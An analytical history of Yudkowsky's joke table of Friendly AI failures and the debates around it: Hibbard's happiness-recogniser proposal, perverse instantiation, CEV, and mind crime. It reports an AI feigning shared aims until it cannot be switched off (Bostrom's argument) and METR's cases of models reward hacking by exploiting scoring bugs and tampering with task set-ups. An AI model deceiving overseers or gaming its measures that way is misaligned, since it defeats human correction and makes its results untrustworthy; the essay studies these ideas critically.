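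Bostrom later used the same example, an AI that converts the solar system into computing hardware to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, to illustrate what he called infrastructure profusion. Yudkowsky was fairly relaxed about it in 2001. He argued that a Friendly AI would be solving the problem because someone had asked it to, so killing that person would defeat the purpose, and an AI clever enough to convert the solar system would notice this. If it were prone to such errors, its programmers would have seen many harmless ones in the laboratory first. The remaining danger was that somebody might make the Riemann Hypothesis the AI's highest goal, which he said would take "sheer gibbering stupidity". The AI would then have the task without the background that gave it a point, such as having someone to report the answer to.

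Yudkowsky later became less relaxed. In a June 2006 e-mail to Hibbard, he wrote that he no longer held the ideas in *Creating Friendly AI* and called it "a legitimate example of what not to do".

### The argument with Hibbard

The exchange that produced the mannequins began as an argument about politics. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) objected that the institute had not rigorously defined words such as "valid" and "good", so wealthy organisations could define them to suit themselves. He wanted government regulation, and Yudkowsky challenged him to name one specific, enforceable rule that would make a safe Singularity more likely.

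Hibbard answered on 29 May 2003. Under his rule, any learning machine that can perform more than a certain number of operations per second (he guessed 10^15) would have to start with human happiness as the only thing its training rewards. To measure that happiness, experts in human behaviour would train a second program to recognise it in faces, voices and body language.

Yudkowsky objected that the machine would be rewarded for whatever the recogniser accepted, including the mannequins and a drug that made people euphoric. Even a machine able to replace people might behave well for a while if it calculated that it would lose the fight. The mannequins meet all three conditions of perverse instantiation and are much closer to Bostrom's smile example than any entry in the table is.

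Hibbard replied the next day that a machine like that would not be intelligent. He took intelligence to mean having a model of the world good enough to predict the long-term effects of one's actions. Such a model would link human happiness to family, food, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and the machine would try to promote those. He compared the machine to a baby, who at first values only its mother's warmth, milk and smiles, but whose values grow into a rich attachment as it learns about her. He added that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with "a doll and a tape recording".

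Hibbard's example of his wife assumes what he needed to show. He cares about her and not only about the sound, so he doesn't want the tape recording. A machine rewarded for the sound alone might learn everything about her and still choose the recording. The baby is better evidence, because something in human development does turn simple rewards into love for a person. But evolution shaped babies' brains for this, and Hibbard gave no reason to expect the same of a machine.

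He also objected, fairly, that Yudkowsky's argument would work against any goal defined by something measurable, and that the institute's alternative was to leave the goal undefined, which gave an unscrupulous builder a loophole.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky resumed the argument in 2006, after Yudkowsky criticised Hibbard's idea in a draft book chapter. This time the example was a galaxy full of microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do and would not be fooled by such pictures. In the same June e-mail, Yudkowsky replied that nobody would be fooling it. "The AI *is* the code," he wrote, so no separate mind would review the code and reject it if it did the wrong thing. He argued that a young AI couldn't make billions of tiny faces, so nobody would have the chance to teach it that they don't count as smiles. Once it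 could make them, all those smiling faces would outweigh a few horrified human frowns.

This is a stronger argument than the one about mannequins, because it explains why training might miss the error. It still depends on how the recogniser treats cases it has never seen. If the recogniser classified strange cases as people would, the smiley faces would produce no reward. Hibbard hadn't described how to ensure this, and Yudkowsky hadn't built a system that failed as he predicted.

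### Wishes without an AI

Yudkowsky returned to wishes in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). The essay opens with a legalistic wish for good health that limits illness to ten days in a row or fifteen in a year. He then describes three kinds of genies: those you can safely tell to do what you *should* wish for, those that are dangerous whatever you wish for, and those that aren't very powerful or intelligent.

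The main example is an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which has no mind and makes a chosen outcome more likely. Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you ask for her to be far from its centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. You could add that she must be alive, but then she might be badly injured, and each repaired wish still leaves out something else you care about. Yudkowsky concluded that a wish is safe only if it contains everything that matters to you.

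In a note he later added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky objected to people citing the essay as proof that he had expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding human values. He pointed out that its example isn't about an AI. The essay is about how complicated human values are, and therefore how much someone would have to get an AI to *want*.

### Would a superintelligence be so literal?

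Hibbard's reply is a version of a common objection, that a machine clever enough to take over the world would surely know what people meant by "make us smile". Bostrom agrees that it would know, but argues that because its goal is to make people smile, it would care what the programmers meant only where this helped it produce smiles. It might find out what they meant so that it could pretend to share their aims until they could no longer switch it off.

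The machine Bostrom describes understands the request, unlike the golem in the Devil's Contract stories, and bears no grudge, unlike the djinn, their other main character. Yudkowsky had allowed for such a machine in 2001, when he wrote that some of the better speculations gave an AI an unforeseen tendency that was nothing like a human one.

IEET reports that the AI researcher Richard Loosemore argued that this answer assumes a style of AI that nobody has to build. Bostrom's machine keeps its goal separate from the rest of its knowledge, so later understanding cannot correct the goal. Loosemore preferred a design in which a huge number of constraints, drawn from all the machine's knowledge, influence every decision. A plan that horrified the people it was supposed to please would then conflict with most of that knowledge.

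A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* considered the goal "Make 10 paperclips and then do nothing", with the added condition that the AI must not kill anyone or disturb the world. The commenter argued that if programmers know how to make an AI understand and pursue "make 10 paperclips", they should be able to do the same for "without killing people".

Bostrom's answer shows that understanding an intention doesn't by itself produce a motive to follow it. Loosemore was right that whether a machine has that motive depends on its design, and Bostrom's answer doesn't establish that builders will inevitably leave it out. But Loosemore also needed a way to make the machine's knowledge of what people want control its actions, and connecting that knowledge to its actions doesn't guarantee such control.

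Recent AI models provide some evidence, because they often understand a task and cheat on it anyway. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on a measure without doing the work the measure is meant to track. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, described several cases in which models exploited bugs in the scoring code or tampered with a task's set-up. When asked, the models disavowed such methods and showed that they knew users didn't want them. The rate of cheating varied widely between tasks.

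These cases are small, but in each one a system scored high on a stated measure while violating the intention behind it. They count against the idea that a system will do what people mean once it is clever enough to know what they mean. They don't much resemble entry 3, though, because today's models are generally good at telling a figure of speech from a request.

### The Rubik's Cube

Entry 29, added in the revised version of Yudkowsky's table, is about training instead of wishes. It describes an AI that was tested on Rubik's Cube in "its very earliest stages". As an adult, the AI "treats all objects as special cases of Rubik's Cubes and solves them". The players decide what solving other objects, such as a dog or a person, means.

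In the Rubik's Cube entry, the AI's makers gave it a puzzle as an early test, probably expecting it to move on, but it treated the rest of the world as part of the puzzle. This isn't perverse instantiation, because nobody asked the AI to solve everything. It is more like what researchers now call goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training and then pursues it in situations where its makers wanted something else. The match isn't exact, because the AI might have the wrong goal or might mistakenly believe that everything really is a Rubik's Cube.

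Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a more serious version of the problem in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow a modern AI through training instead of writing its goals, and that training, which rewards behaviour, can leave the AI with wants that nobody chose. They compare this to the human taste for sweetness, which evolved because sugar supplied energy. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy.

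In the joke, anyone who knew about the early test could afterwards trace the AI's obsession to it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the connection between training and final goals to be much harder to trace, and too complicated for developers to predict. The Rubik's Cube entry also wasn't in the 2003 e-mail, and Yudkowsky may not have written it, so it would be a mistake to treat it as an early statement of their view.

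## Who has used the table since, and what it influenced

In his e-mail, Yudkowsky called the table "soon-to-be-infamous", but few later works are known to mention it. One academic paper cites it, two LessWrong users reposted it, and visitors to the SL4 wiki suggested extra outcomes. Several better-known works contain similar ideas, but there is no sign that these came from the table.

### The academic citation

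Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, from about 2018 judging by its references, sorts several dozen possible disasters by how powerful the AI is and by who or what causes the harm. They mention the table once, in the introduction, calling it "humorous but frightening". It comes first in a short survey of earlier lists, probably because the survey runs roughly in order of date; the next item is from 2015. Turchin and Denkenberger also wanted to recover "orphaned" risks, which somebody once described but researchers no longer discuss, and that may be why they included a joke.

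Most of the table would not fit their classification. They count only disasters that cause human extinction or end civilisation, so the explosion and the Minnesota bureaucracy wouldn't qualify. They also explicitly leave out mind crime, which rules out entry 22, with its hidden suffering.

The paper comes closest to the table in its section on AIs built to be benevolent. Several cases there resemble Yudkowsky's outcomes, but the authors don't credit him for any of these cases.

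| Case in the paper | Similar entry | Source the paper cites |
|---|---|---|
| The AI takes commands literally | 3: literal wishes | None |
| The AI counts animals and computers as "humans" | 5: votes for animals, plants and machines | None |
| The AI looks for shared human values and arrives at those of animals | 19: bonobo morality | A 2016 paper on mammalian values |
| The AI takes its values from the most popular television series | 4: life inside a random novel, show or game | A 2016 ranking of television shows |
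| The AI confines people to protect them from injury | 26: no pain, but tickling and homework | A novel by the Strugatsky brothers, for the general idea of doing people good against their will |

The second case is probably the nearest match, since both AIs take the wrong beings into account, but Yudkowsky's AI holds votes, while the one in the paper might wipe out humanity as a threat to future non-human civilisations. The television case is less similar than it looks. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine an AI that infers what people value from what they watch, concludes that they want *Game of Thrones*, and builds a paradise that is "utter hell". The AI in entry 4 picks its show at random, with no theory of human values. Turchin and Denkenberger knew the table and could have borrowed from it without saying so, but anyone looking for ways to misread a benevolent goal might think of these cases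 independently.

An earlier chart of AI failures by Turchin also suggests that the table was not an important source. He presented the chart, *A Map*, at a LessWrong meet-up in Moscow in June 2015. It already had the paper's basic sequence, with failures before the AI starts improving itself, while it is breaking out of confinement, and after it has taken over the world. Turchin wrote that most of the ideas came from a chapter by Yudkowsky on AI and global risk, a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Ben Goertzel's blog and a blog called hitthelimit, and he did not list the table.

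One idea on the map, that an advanced AI might halt, resembles entry 20, where the AI goes silent after an hour, but Turchin credits it to hitthelimit, a Russian-language blog. As he summarises the blog's argument, a self-improving AI eventually becomes able to complete any task in a finite time, and stops once it has completed its tasks.

No other academic citation is known, and none from 2025 or 2026 has turned up, though some may exist.

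### Reposts and new outcomes

LessWrong user hankx7787 linked to the table in a post titled *Humor: GURPS Friendly AI* on 4 February 2013, calling it "hidden internet gold". Kaj Sotala, who had co-written a survey of responses to catastrophic AI risk, also linked to it on 31 August 2020. In his title, he changed "Friendly AI" to "AI Alignment", which had become the usual name for the field.

Neither post attracted much attention. LessWrong's humour tag shows 16 points and 28 comments for the first, and 24 points and two comments for the second. By comparison, Scott Alexander's *Transhumanist Fables*, posted in May 2013, has 137 points, and a post introducing "objective dog ratings", published two days before Sotala's, has 20 points and seven comments.

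Visitors to the SL4 wiki mostly responded to the table by inventing more outcomes. OlieNcLean suggested an AI that converts to a religion, which the players choose by rolling on another table. The AI then grants only wishes that fit the religion's fundamentalist doctrines. In a second version, the AI makes itself the religion's pope or god. An anonymous visitor proposed that everything works until a passing starship captain talks the AI out of existence, presumably a reference to *Star Trek*. Another suggested an AI that destroys the world but is "very friendly and polite about it".

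In one of Robin Lee Powell's less whimsical suggestions, the AI kills everyone who knew that a Singularity was possible but did nothing material to help, and then treats the survivors well. This resembles Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment described by Turchin and Denkenberger in which a future AI tortures people who did too little to create it. The basilisk is blackmail and depends on people taking the threat seriously beforehand, whereas Powell's AI kills people without threatening them first. Powell's wiki comment is undated, so it is unclear which idea came first.

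### Starglider's objection

Another wiki visitor, Starglider, connected the table with coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, a year after the table. Under CEV, an AI would act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, instead of on what people currently ask for. The table contains parts of this idea. The AI in entry 24 predicts a fear that the !Kung don't yet have, and the one in entry 19 "re-extrapolates" its morality from bonobos.

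Starglider wrote that all the outcomes in the table could result from CEV, "either because you made an error implementing it, or Just Because". In the second case, the outcome would in theory not be a critical failure for anyone who accepts that CEV is right in principle "no matter what it produces".

The part about errors is a weak objection, because a bad enough mistake in almost any design could lead to almost anything. It is also exaggerated, since no AI design could turn the universe into a webcomic if it wasn't one already.

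The "Just Because" part is more serious. Suppose an AI carries out CEV correctly and concludes that people should make all their decisions through group sex. A supporter of CEV could accept this, on the grounds that wiser people would have chosen it, but then entry 19 would no longer be a failure. The supporter could instead reject it, but that would mean judging CEV by some other standard. Ordinary people also couldn't tell from the strangeness of the instructions alone whether they came from a correct extrapolation or a bug.

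A defender could reply that moral progress often looks strange in advance. Yudkowsky expected people of the future to consider his own generation barbarians, so he could hardly demand that an improved morality match present opinion. That is fair, but the defender still needs a reason to trust the process other than liking its results. Turchin and Denkenberger give two reasons to doubt it. The extrapolation might never converge, or it might end up with the values of one particular group.

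When hankx7787 copied Starglider's comment into the 2013 post, a reader complained that it didn't seem to belong there, and the reply was that it was "the most interesting thing of all that I found". Another reader answered the question in entry 24 by proposing to tell the AI to turn the !Kung into gods and carry out their CEV "to the exclusion of everyone else's". The !Kung stand for the person answering, so this reader could be asking to become a god.

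### Entry 22 and mind crime

The closest later parallel to any entry is Yudkowsky's own *Nonperson Predicates* (2008). In entry 22, simple people die when a young AI stops imagining them. Yudkowsky treats similar possibilities seriously in the 2008 post. He asks what would happen if an AI created trillions of models "that are actually people, who die when they are disproven". He also asks whether a human mind is the simplest mind that can be sentient, and whether a fairly young AI might create a sentient one by accident.

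This time he also proposed a safeguard called a nonperson predicate, a test for the AI's models that always returns 1 for a person and may return either 0 or 1 for anything else. A result of 0 therefore guarantees that a model is not a person. A test that always returned 1 would be safe, but it would never clear any model for use. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no nontrivial test. The post's sequel, *Nonsentient Optimizers*, discusses the other half of entry 22, the suffering of the AI itself, and returns to his hope of building an AI that is not a person.

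Yudkowsky doesn't mention the table in *Nonperson Predicates*. He says the problem is so scary that he usually doesn't talk about it, although he had joked about it in the table five years earlier. The simplest explanation for the likeness is that he was still worried about the problem. The table shows that he had the idea by October 2003.

Bostrom's term "mind crime" dates from 2014. EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode* defines it as the mistreatment of "morally relevant computational processes". Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment, credits the term to Bostrom and the nonperson predicate to Yudkowsky, and doesn't mention the table. Its article also says that "literally nobody" discusses the problem outside Yudkowsky's institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom led at Oxford. One commenter, Ryan Carey, disagreed, pointing to utilitarians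 and the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Bostrom may have thought of the idea himself, but the circle was still small enough that he could also have met it in conversation or in the 2008 post. All of these are more likely than his having taken it from a paragraph in a joke.

The later accounts also disagree about how bad such a failure would be. The EA Forum includes mind crime among failures that cause an existential catastrophe. Arbital's article describes a possible disaster that would be orders of magnitude larger than the Holocaust but would leave humanity's long-term future intact. Entry 22 is closer to Arbital's version, since nothing else goes wrong in it.

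Arbital's article also makes Starglider's claim more plausible for this entry than for most of the others. An AI may have to model people in great detail to extrapolate what they would want, and very detailed models are the most likely to be conscious. CEV could then cause mass deaths inside the machine even if it eventually gave the right answer. Asking the AI to work out what counts as a person wouldn't avoid the problem, since it might create and destroy people in the process. A commenter, Bogdan Butnaru, noticed that a nonperson predicate could have the same flaw if the test itself were complicated enough.

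### Flawed paradises in fiction

In Yudkowsky's short story "Failed Utopia #4-2" (2009), an AI separates men from women and gives them artificial partners designed to suit them better than other humans could. The main character, who is married, is horrified. Entry 11 of the table, in which the project produces the perfect girlfriend or boyfriend, describes a similar mistake in one line, but doesn't mention the loss of existing relationships, which the story treats as serious. Yudkowsky wrote both, so the resemblance doesn't show that the table influenced anyone else.

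A commenter on the 2013 repost said that "Friendship is Optimal", a 2012 story by Iceman, was entry 10 of the original table, the subculture entry, come true. In the story, an AI that runs a *My Little Pony* game has the goal of satisfying people's values "through friendship and ponies", and it persuades them to upload themselves into a pony world. The comparison is good, but the AI's makers included ponies in its goal, whereas the AI in entry 10 fixes on its subculture for no stated reason. The story's setting matches the virtual world of entry 4 at least as well.

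The commenter pointed out a likeness but did not suggest that Iceman had used the table. Iceman is not known to have mentioned the table, and the story draws on ideas about AI that were common on LessWrong by then.

LessWrong users also played a game about AI failures, described in the post *The Friendly AI Game*. One person proposes a utility function (a formal statement of what an AI should value), and others look for ways it could go horribly wrong. Yudkowsky's players instead roll dice to get a disaster and have to imagine how it came about. According to the post, the idea for the LessWrong game came from a London meet-up, where somebody suggested an AI that cared only about one small area. A user called Cipergoth replied that it would probably turn the rest of the universe into a factory for improving that area, and said that finding such flaws would make a "fun game".
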